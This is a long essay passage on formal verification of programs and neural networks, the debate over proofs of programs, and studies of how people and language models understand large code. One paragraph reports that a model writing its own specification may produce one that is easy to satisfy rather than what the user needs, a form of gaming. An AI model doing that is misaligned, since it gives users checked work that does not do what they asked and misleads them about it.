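A proof about a C program is of little use if the compiler mistranslates the program. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler for most of C with a proof that it translates programs correctly. The development had 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and took about 3 person-years. The compiler made up 14 per cent of the lines, the definitions of the languages 10 per cent, and the proof the other 76 per cent. According to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years of work by 2018.

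The theorem is that if CompCert produces machine code from a source program, and the source program never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the machine code behaves exactly as the source program should. Behaviour here means whether the program stops, and its sequence of inputs and outputs. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this theorem. He leaves it to testing to check whether CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

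CompCert translates a program in 14 passes, each with its own proof. One pass decides where to keep the program's variables. A processor has only a few fast storage places, called registers, so several variables may have to share one. The proof needs an invariant that links the program before the pass with the program after it. The invariant is that a variable's value is in its assigned place whenever the program may still read that value. Requiring this of every variable at all times would forbid sharing.

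Leroy's compiler uses an unverified program to choose where to store each variable. A small verified program then checks that no two variables needed at the same time share a place. If the check fails, the compiler stops. As with many hard search problems, checking an answer is easier than proving that the search always finds a good one.

According to a March 2026 announcement on CompCert's website, the company AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus, had qualified the compiler for software in a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72 airliners. For the first time, using a compiler counted as evidence in certifying critical flight software.

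### Faults in and around verified programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

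CompCert also produced wrong code, but the errors came from parts that nobody had proved correct, such as the one that reads C source files and simplifies them. Another fault was in the formal description of the processor's instructions, which set no limit on a number that must fit in 16 bits. CompCert's proof was correct for the processor as described, but the compiler could output numbers that were too large, and the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them.

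Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified passes. They reported that CompCert had none of the faults they had found in the middle stages of all the other compilers, and that after six years of processor time they could not make its latest version produce wrong code (quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, a 2019 post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog). This is probably the best evidence that a proof makes a practical difference, since the testers had no stake in the proof and their method had found faults in every other compiler.

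In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers at once and keep their data consistent. They found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in specifications and two were in the tools that ran the verification. The researchers found no faults in the verified protocols.

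So in both studies the faults were at the edge of what had been proved, or in what the proof assumed. A specification can be wrong, unproved code can misuse proved code, and the proof tools can have faults, like the one that let Lean accept a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Anjana Rajan, in a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), adds that a system may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proven.

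### The dispute over program verification

In 1979 Lipton, with Richard De Millo and Alan Perlis, published the best-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the theorem elsewhere without finding a problem, not because a formal proof exists. Most published proofs contain gaps, and this process catches the ones that matter.

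In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for people to read, discuss and check as mathematicians do with proofs of theorems. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to a verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". He can't read the proof, and nobody else will want to. They also doubted that the method would scale from textbook examples to working systems, whose specifications are long and arbitrary and keep changing.

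The prediction about working systems has not held up well. The imaginary proof is 67 times as long as its program, while the proof of seL4 is only 23 times as long as its C code. The seL4 team also kept its proof up to date for years while the kernel changed. A checking program can go through every line of a proof, however tedious. People then have to trust the checker, but it can be small, and it gets tested on thousands of different proofs. Klein and colleagues note that Isabelle can also write out its proofs in a form that an independent checker can confirm.

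De Millo, Lipton and Perlis have a stronger case about specifications. No checker can determine whether a specification expresses what people want. Trustworthy Systems admits in *The Proof* that formal proofs establish exactly what was stated, which is not necessarily what anyone meant. This still requires a social process in which people read the specification, argue about it and use the system. But they have less to read. In the same notation, seL4's specification is a third of the size of the C code, and its ideas are simpler.

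The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished a program as an abstract object from a program as something that causes a physical machine to behave in a certain way. We can prove things about the first by reasoning alone, but how a physical machine behaves also depends on wires, heat and manufacturing, which we can learn about only from experience. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform, and that the idea of "program verification" is appealing because people confuse the two senses.

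Ten computer scientists signed an angry letter in reply. They mainly complained that Fetzer had refuted a claim nobody in the field made. The logician Jon Barwise answered more calmly that the same problem arises wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge proves something about a model, and she needs other evidence that the steel matches it.

Fetzer's distinction is correct, and early programmers knew it from experience. The Manchester computer made so many intermittent errors that Turing advised its users to divide a calculation into short parts and run each part twice. More recent hardware can fail in subtler ways. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit processors that give the right results but leak secrets through small differences in timing. A proof that assumes no such leaks remains valid, but it does not apply to those processors.

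The proof is still useful, because it lets an engineer who wants to rely on seL4 worry mostly about the hardware and the other stated assumptions, which she can test directly, rather than also about 8,700 lines of C. Some assumptions can become part of the proof. If Turing had added the condition that *n* is at most 14, his proof would have covered the 40-digit words too, although he would still have had to assume that the machine stored them reliably.

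### Assurance and understanding

A proof can guarantee that a program meets its specification even if no single person has followed the whole proof. Its other benefits depend on how people wrote it.

Someone who knows that seL4's C code does only what the specification allows can use the specification, which is shorter, to say what the kernel does and predict much of its behaviour without reading the code. But she still can't explain how the kernel does it.

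The invariants can sometimes show why a program works, as well as helping to prove that it does. For example, before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must establish that nothing in the block is still in use. Access to anything in seL4 requires a token called a capability, and the kernel keeps a family tree of which capabilities come from which. Instead of searching the whole memory for references to the block, the kernel makes one quick check of whether the block's capability has any descendants. Two of the proved invariants, slightly simplified, show why this is enough. Everything in use has at least one capability, and any capability for something inside the block must descend from the block's own. So if there are no descendants, nothing in the block is in use.

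Other proofs establish a result without explaining it. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about colouring whole numbers with a computer proof that took up about 200 terabytes. The proof splits the problem into a vast number of cases and eliminates each one. A checker can confirm it, but as far as anyone knows it contains no general reason for the answer. A proof of this kind about a program would fully assure us that the program does what it should, but not explain why.

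Most proofs of real systems are somewhere in between. People had to invent the invariants used to prove seL4 correct, so each one once made sense to somebody, even if nobody holds them all in mind at once. When people no longer write the proofs, some invariants may never have made sense to anyone.

### Proofs written by language models

Writing proofs is a promising task for language models because a proof checker can reject their mistakes. If the checker is sound and the specification is right, nobody needs to trust the model or follow its reasoning.

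In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published *A benchmark for vericoding*, with 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and enough of a proof to satisfy the checker. Models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds much of the proof by itself, 44 per cent in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny problems, which provide the program and leave out only the invariants and other hints, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the rates in late 2026 are probably higher. But most of these tasks are short exercises, and success on them is little evidence of how models would do on a system in which 150 invariants depend on one another.

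The 96 per cent is still striking, because Turing left the work of supplying invariants to the program's author, and Floyd did not expect a machine to do it. For short programs, a language model can now often recover the invariants needed to check the program when its author has left them out.

Getting the specification right is harder. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a model could easily prove that it does. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This omission is easy to spot, but a similar one would be much harder to spot in a 4,900-line specification.

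A model that also writes the specification may produce one that is easy to satisfy, whether or not it is what the user needs. In Verina, a 2025 benchmark of 189 Lean tasks by Zhe Ye and colleagues, the best model wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for only about half of the tasks. It succeeded at fewer than 5 per cent of proofs on a single attempt. The low success rate for proofs matters less in the long run, because the checker rejects a failed proof but cannot detect a bad specification.

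People can test a specification as they would a program, by checking that it accepts a known right answer and rejects some wrong ones, such as the empty list. They can also prove that it has consequences they care about. The seL4 team, for example, proved that the kernel's specification keeps programs from reading one another's data, a property much easier to recognise as desirable than the specification's details.

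### Proofs about trained networks

For a neural network, the usual method resembles the interval analyser. A verifier starts with a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit can take. The computed ranges can be much wider than the true ones. Suppose the input is between 0 and 1, two units each pass it on unchanged, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but an analyser that tracks only the two ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Better verifiers also track how each value depends on the input, which gives the correct result of 0. When that is not enough, they pick a unit that could be either on or off and treat the two cases separately. Each additional unit split this way can double the number of cases.

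In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied a verifier called Reluplex to networks for an experimental system that tells aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units and about 13,000 weights. The researchers proved, for example, that for certain ranges of distance and speed, most of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This specification is unusually good because each network's five inputs all have a physical meaning, such as distance or speed.

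Verifiers have since handled much larger networks. By 2022, an annual competition for these tools included problems about VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 138 million weights, and the leading tools solved some of them. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many weights. But size is only part of the difficulty, and what is proved about a large network may be very modest. A typical property for an image network is that its answer stays the same when the pixels of one particular picture change by a tiny amount. A proof of this covers only that picture and its slight variations. Proving that the network recognises every picture that shows a cat would require a formula for all such pictures, which nobody can write.

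Some researchers use proofs to measure how well people understand a network. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, which they had trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They wanted to prove that a network was right on at least a certain share of all inputs. Running it on every input gives the exact share but takes longest and explains nothing. They also tried about a hundred shorter proof strategies that used what they had learned about how the network works. In general, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and the more accurate that understanding was, the closer the proved share came to the true one.

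Even in these tiny networks, the explanation never accounted for every weight. It left small deviations with no visible pattern, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer the wrong way at once. These worst cases added up over the whole network, so the guarantees were much weaker than the network's actual performance.

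## How well people and language models read and test large programs

Few programs have a proof like seL4's. People learn about the rest mostly by reading and running them. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied programmers doing both, usually with programs that fit on a page.

### Experts and broken conventions

Soloway and Ehrlich proposed in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984) that expert programmers recognise stock fragments of code, called plans, rather than reading one symbol at a time. A plan might keep a running total or search a list for its largest item. Experts also expect other programmers to follow conventions, such as giving a variable a name that fits its use.

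To test this, Soloway and Ehrlich asked people to fill in a gap in short programs without telling them what the programs were for. In one version of a program, a variable called MAX starts at 0. The program reads numbers one at a time and copies a number into MAX if it is greater than MAX, but the word "greater" is missing. In the other version, MAX starts at 1,000,000. That makes sense only if the program is looking for the smallest number, so the right answer is "less", although the name MAX suggests "greater".

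*Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) lists the participants as 94 novice students, 45 advanced students and 41 people from industry. The advanced students did much better than the novices on the conventional versions of the programs, but lost most of that lead on the unconventional ones. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* summarizes the result as showing that programs that do not follow the usual plans are hard to understand, particularly for more experienced programmers.

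Experts seem to read programs quickly largely because they guess what the code does from a few familiar signs. Nobody could get through a large program without guessing this way, but it works only as far as the people who wrote the program shared the reader's habits. It also makes some mistakes hard to catch, because an expert who sees a variable named MAX may not check what it holds.

### Confusing patterns a few symbols long

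In 2017 Dan Gopstein and colleagues looked for the smallest pieces of code that programmers reliably misread, which they called atoms of confusion. According to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), they took candidate patterns from code already known to be confusing, such as winners of a contest for obscure C programs, and asked programmers to work out by hand what small snippets would do. They counted a programmer as confused if the answer differed from what the rules of the language require. In C, for example, 013 means 11, because a leading zero marks a number written in base eight. Fifteen of the 19 candidates caused significantly more errors than plainer code that did the same thing.

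Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the experiment in Java with 132 computer science students. For 7 of 14 patterns, the students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make a mistake with the confusing version than with the plain one. The figure of 56 is probably a ratio of odds, since any error rate above 2 per cent would come to more than 100 per cent if multiplied by 56. If 5 per cent of readers got the plain version wrong, 56 times the odds would mean that about 75 per cent got the confusing one wrong.

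These patterns are common in real software. Gopstein's group later found an average of one every 23 lines in 14 large open-source projects. At that rate, Linux would contain about 1.4 million, and a reader who misread only one in a thousand would make 1,400 mistakes. Kernel developers have far more practice with C than students have with Java, so their error rate may be much lower, but nobody has measured it at that scale. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) reports a survey in which most programmers recognised certain patterns as confusing but were often reluctant to rewrite code that worked.

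### Attempts to measure readability

If a computer could measure how hard code is to understand, engineers could find the dangerous parts of a large program without first reading all of it. Many tools are said to measure this. The best-known measure, cyclomatic complexity, essentially counts the decisions in a piece of code and adds one, so the short leap-year program scores 2.

The evidence for such measures is poor. *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study* (Chin and Holmes, 2026) compared 16 earlier studies and found that they often contradict one another. For example, three teams analysed the same ratings, which 120 students gave to snippets of 4 to 11 lines. The first team concluded that long lines and many names per line did the most harm. The second explained the ratings better with three other measures, including the number of lines, and found that the first team's model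 did not work well beyond 7 lines. The third blamed the number of names and assignments. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues tried 121 measures of code and found that none correlated strongly with understanding, and that the reader's experience predicted it better than any of them.

Researchers can measure how well people understand code by asking them how readable it is, timing them, or questioning them about it, and the results need not agree. In Scalabrino's studies, professionals took longer than students and also did better, so a long reading time can be a sign of care. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) pooled about 24,000 judgements of 427 snippets to test cognitive complexity, a newer measure that penalises nested decisions. The measure correlated with reading time and with people's opinions of the code, but the results were mixed on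 whether it correlated with correct answers. Even for time alone, *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) cites models whose predictions were wrong by about 30 per cent on average.

Most of these experiments used fewer than 75 lines of code at a time. The longest text in Chin and Holmes's comparison had 252 lines, and Linux is about 130,000 times as long. One experiment used a whole project, but with only 21 students. The short texts also came without the surrounding program, so experiments that use them can't show how people cope when a fault's cause is in one file and its effect in another.

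Chin and Holmes studied existing code instead of running an experiment on people. They measured 604,000 methods, the named blocks into which programmers divide code, from 49 professionally managed projects. The usual measures followed length closely, so experiments that hold length fixed may remove most of what matters. Methods with comments were generally longer and more complex than those without, which fits the idea that programmers add explanations where they expect trouble but doesn't show that the explanations help. Chin and Holmes argue that all this code must have been comprehensible to someone, because other developers reviewed it. But approval is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a reviewer who misreads a line the way its author did will also approve it.

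### How professionals spend their time

Evidence about how people understand programs of realistic size has to come from observing them at work. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 78 professional developers at two Chinese companies for two weeks each, a total of 3,148 working hours. The developers worked on seven projects, which ranged from 300,000 to 11 million lines. On average, they spent 57.6 per cent of their time on comprehension, 24 per cent on finding their way around and only 5 per cent on editing code.

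The recording software could not observe understanding, so it counted scrolling through a page, and any pause between one second and five minutes, as comprehension. Such pauses could include distraction as well as thought. Xia and colleagues compared the software's results with two developers' own classification of videos of their work, and the shares of time agreed to within a quarter of a percentage point. This supports the rules, though two developers are a small check for a study of 78. The participants were also volunteers, and only 83 of the 410 developers invited initially took part.

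The researchers then examined 200 cases in which a developer spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand something. Missing or inadequate comments contributed to 46 per cent of them, unsuccessful web searches to 42 per cent, poor documents to 40 per cent and meaningless names to 38 per cent. In one method, five objects for reading files were named "br1" to "br5", and developers kept going back to check which was which. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones did.

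These figures show that understanding large programs takes a lot of time, but not how often people succeed. The same record of clicks and pauses could come from developers who understood everything they needed to or from developers who changed code they only half understood.

### Naur on what programmers know

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that adding the missing comments would not have solved the problem. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, which he calls a theory, and that the program text and documents are secondary. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

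He gives two cases. In the first, group A had written a compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B was highly motivated and had the full program text, extensive design notes and the right to ask group A for advice. Yet in several major cases, it ignored facilities that the notes discussed at length and proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Members of group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

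The second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, starting with its design. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help. Other groups ran the system at particular sites. They had its documentation and full guidance, but regularly had problems that the first group could easily solve.

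According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each part of the code deals with, why the code is as it is, and how best to change it when the world changes. Knowing how to change it depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur holds that no list of criteria can capture such resemblances, just as none can capture the resemblance between two faces. He also repeats the argument, which Polanyi took from Kant, that applying rules by further rules leads to a regress. Naur therefore considers a program dead when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and gives useful results. He calls reviving it from documents alone "strictly impossible", though he soon adds that a revival is costly and may produce a theory different from the original.

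The two cases support only the weaker claim that good documents did not give capable people the builders' understanding in the time they had. It may still be possible to write that understanding down, since group A evidently expressed it whenever it corrected a proposal. Naur also had no comparison, such as a third group with the same documents and an extra year. The argument from resemblance is no stronger. People can't state criteria for recognising faces either, but a network can learn to do it from examples, and a new programmer might learn a program's theory from the code in a similar way.

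Some programs have been revived successfully, which counts against Naur. In 2019 a group of enthusiasts published source code for the 1996 game *Super Mario 64*, which they had reconstructed from the machine instructions without its makers' help. It compiles to exactly the same program, and others soon adapted it to run on ordinary computers and added features. The enthusiasts had an advantage over a stranger to a factory system, because anyone can find out what the game is for by playing it. Naur could reply that they built a theory of their own. But then he is only calling it impossible to recover the original programmers' exact thoughts, which nobody needs to maintain a program.

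### Programs that nobody understands

Naur assumed that a living program has a team that understands it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had already denied this for some large systems. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described systems that teams put together over many years rather than designed. By the time such a system comes into use, most of its original programmers have left, and no single person or small team can understand how it works. Others patch it to keep it running, but they can't fully foresee the effects. He made an exception for programs that rest on a well-understood theory, such as physics, because people can use the theory to work out what the program should do and why.

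Weizenbaum's claim can mean that no individual knows the whole of a large program, or, more strongly, that nobody understands some parts of it at all. The first is almost certainly true of a program the size of Linux, because just reading it would take so long. But no individual knows the whole of an airliner or a tax code either, and people may still understand every part between them. Linux also gives some support to the stronger reading. Its developers keep a file listing who is responsible for each part and marking some parts as orphans. Even if nobody now understands an orphaned driver, someone could no doubt learn how it works.

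Experts who each understand one part of a program may still not understand how the parts interact. A program with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts, and a fault may occur only when three or more parts act together. Designers reduce the number of possible interactions by letting parts communicate only in a few fixed ways, as seL4's designers did. The patched systems Weizenbaum described had lost such restrictions or never had them. He based his claim on experience and did not measure anyone's understanding, but the decay of the compiler Naur wrote about is an example of what Weizenbaum described.

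### What testing can establish

Engineers who can't understand a program can test it instead, but testing would take too long to show that it is reliable enough for lives to depend on it. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion, or about 10<sup>−10</sup> per hour. A program that only just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours, which is more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the average wait for a failure would be 114 years.

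A test that lasts only as long as the average time to one failure is too short to give confidence in a program. If a program fails at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>. To give a program that is just too unreliable less than a 1 per cent chance of passing the test, *rT* must be at least 4.6. So the test with 10,000 copies would have to run for about 525 years without a failure.

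More modest claims are practical to test. Showing with the same confidence that a program fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes only 19 days with 100 copies running. The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble those the program will receive in use, which is hard to guarantee for rare emergencies. Strictly speaking, any change to the program also requires a new test, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

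Having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote does not avoid the testing problem, because the benefit depends on how independently the versions fail. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students wrote 27 versions of one program. Over a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because some inputs are hard for everybody. Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving independence for a particular set of versions would take as much testing as the original problem.

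Their result applies no matter how well anyone understands the program, as long as the engineer treats it as a closed box. It doesn't apply to other kinds of evidence, such as a proof, covering every hour of operation, that the hospital pump stays within its dose limit.

### Faults that survived for decades

Some software faults have survived a great many readers, although supporters of open-source software often say that with enough readers every fault is easy to find. One such fault was in binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. To find the middle, most versions added the positions of the first and last remaining items and divided by two.

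That arithmetic is correct, but many languages store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, which allow values only up to 2,147,483,647. If the remaining items run from position 1,200,000,000 to 1,400,000,000, the sum is too large. It wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks for an item at position −847,483,648. Jon Bentley printed a version with this fault in his 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls* and argued from invariants that it was correct. Joshua Bloch used the same calculation in the version he wrote for Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. Bloch described the fault publicly in 2006.

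In his argument, Bentley ignored the limited size of a machine's words, as Turing had in his proof of the factorial routine. The midpoint formula was so familiar that readers had no reason to examine it, much as Soloway and Ehrlich's experts trusted the name MAX. Testers missed the fault because it appears only with lists of more than a billion items, which few computers of the 1980s could have held. Adding half the distance between the two positions to the first one fixes the fault.

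Language models have begun to find old faults too. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for reviewing their code carefully. The model also found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests can run a faulty line many times without using the values that make it fail. According to Anthropic, they had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without revealing the problem.

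These finds are good evidence that a model can notice faults in large programs that expert readers have missed, because other people can confirm a fault once it is pointed out. They are not evidence that the models understand the programs as a whole, since a reader can recognise one wrong assumption in a few dozen lines without knowing what most of the system does. The finds are also little help in estimating how many faults remain, unless one knows what share of the existing faults the model detects.

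### Language models as readers

Language models and people seem to have trouble with similar parts of code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* compared the two on atoms of confusion. It measured the models' perplexity, or how unexpected each piece of text is to a model given what came before. Perplexity rose in the same places where programmers' brain and eye activity showed signs of confusion, and by corresponding amounts. This correlation does not necessarily mean that the models get the code wrong. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* examines whether atoms of confusion harm a model's work.

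A more direct test is to have a model predict a program's output. CRUXEval, which Alex Gu and colleagues published in January 2024, consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. GPT-4 gave the right output for 81 per cent when it reasoned step by step, and by late 2025 the best models scored well above 90 per cent. The task resembles the hand evaluation in Gopstein's experiments, and it too is limited to very short code.

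Long runs are harder for a language model to follow because errors accumulate. If a model follows each step of a program correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and never cancel out, it has about a 37 per cent chance of being right after 1,000 steps. A modern processor carries out 1,000 steps in less than a millionth of a second. A model with access to a computer can run the program instead, but each run gives the answer for only one input.

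EquiBench (2025), by Anjiang Wei and colleagues, tests whether language models can tell if two programs do the same thing on every input. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, but the researchers made 2,400 pairs by methods that settled the answer in advance. In the two hardest categories, the best scores among 19 models were 63.8 and 76.2 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The models often seemed to judge by how similar the code looked.

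Sabaat Haroon and colleagues found the same weakness in 2025 with a different test. They took programs in which a model had correctly located a fault, then made changes that did not affect the programs' behavior, such as renaming variables or adding misleading comments. In roughly four-fifths of the programs, the model could no longer find the fault. Like the advanced students in 1984, the models relied on conventions and did worse when programs broke them. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, given how quickly scores on other programming tasks have risen.

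Naur's account suggests a harder test, which is whether people who know a program well accept a model's changes to it. In early 2026 METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review changes written by models released up to late 2025. All the changes had passed the automated tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or did not fully solve the problem, and others were badly written by the project's standards. Naur had predicted that several changes can produce the same behaviour while only some fit the program's design. But the maintainers would have accepted about half of the changes, even though the models had never worked alongside the people who built those projects.

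### Code that people did not write

Programmers who have a model write their code may learn less about the program than those who write it by hand. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial published in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without it. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

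Participants who asked the assistant for explanations scored better than those who had it write everything. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The trial measured what people remember of a small task immediately after doing it, so we can't infer from it what a team knows about a large program after working with AI for a year and having time to study the parts that caused trouble.

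The amount of code may matter more than what people learn from each piece. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described porting it with AI. The port covered more than 535,000 lines and took 11 days. The reader who finished Linux in three years would need nearly 19 days to read that many lines. When code is ported this fast, people must either divide the reading among many reviewers or rely mainly on tests.

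A port is relatively easy to test because the old program serves as a specification. Developers can compare the two versions' outputs, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. If the new version also keeps the old one's structure, much of what the developers knew about the program remains true. Developers have neither advantage when a model writes a large program from a short description.

By Naur's definition, a program that no person has ever understood would be dead from the start, however well it ran. He tied a program's theory to human beings, but he recognised it by abilities that a model could try to show, such as explaining each part, justifying it and changing it in keeping with the design. If a model could do all this reliably, the program's owners would be like group B, able to get good advice about a system they did not understand. But group B could assume that group A's explanations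 came from the people who had made the design decisions. A model's explanation of its code may be a plausible account produced afterwards, so someone would still have to check it against the program.

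## Trying methods of analysis on machines whose workings are known

An explanation of a program is easiest to check when the correct explanation is already known. Researchers can therefore test a method of analysis on a machine they fully understand. They apply the method as if they knew nothing about the machine, then compare the result with how the machine actually works.

### Neuroscience on a games console

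Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Most computer science students learn how such a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by passing two stored numbers through an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether their methods would lead anyone towards this description.

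The Visual6502 team had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 switching transistors. A simulator based on this map can run the original games and record the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of one animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, so they recorded only the first ten seconds of each game.

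The first method was an algorithm that sorts nerve cells into types by their connections. It also sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into types. Some of these types matched real roles, such as holding a stored digit. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the list of types did not reveal how the processor works.

Neuroscientists also learn about the brain from damage to it, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each one permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, that any game might need,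 though the usual reasoning would label those needed only for *Donkey Kong* "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed to start, but not what they were for.

The next method is to find what makes a cell active. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve cell firing, and compared each transistor's switching rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, as some cells in the visual system do. The paper shows five of them, and none is directly involved in setting the brightness. The match probably arose because the picture and the calculations both change from one stage of a game to another.

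"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also looked for correlations among 64 of the chip's transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but large groups switched together far more often than they would have if the transistors were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in nerve cells and often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. The chip produces this pattern even though its transistors interact in very simple ways. Average activity over regions of the chip also showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.

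Another method tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results. In *Pitfall*, however, it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of thousands of parts as a mixture of a few patterns. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the clock that synchronises the chip's operations, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are important, but they don't show how the processor adds or decodes instructions. An investigator without the list of 25 might not have recognised them.

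Most of these measurements were accurate, but they were misleading because the usual inference from measurement to function does not hold for the chip. For example, if the game fails without a part, it does not follow that the part is for the game.

### Whether the test was fair

One objection is that brains differ from processors. Nerve cells are noisy, have far more connections than transistors and can sometimes take over the work of damaged neighbours. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising from one to the other, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small and deterministic and they could record and alter everything in it. The objection would be stronger with an example of a feature of brains that makes a particular method work. The obvious candidate is that each brain area has its own function,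 but they think this is only roughly true, and the chip has specialised areas too.

Another objection to "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" is that it chose the behaviours badly, because a game uses many of the processor's functions at once. The paper largely agrees. If the chip had been made to repeat a single arithmetic operation, removing transistors might have revealed the parts that do arithmetic. The paper replies that neuroscientists can't make a brain do only one thing either. This defends the comparison, but it also means that part of the failure came from the experiments rather than the methods.

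*Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* because of the program on its cartridge, which is not part of the processor. In the terms of the 1949 seminar, Jonas and Kording were studying the machine, not the program put into it. Work on the transistors alone could have revealed the adder, but it could not have explained the difference between the games.

The study also has no numerical score. The two researchers already knew how the chip worked, and they judged for themselves how far the results fell short of explaining it. They think neuroscientists could understand a processor but would not do so with their current approaches, and that someone who expected to find an adder could have searched for one.

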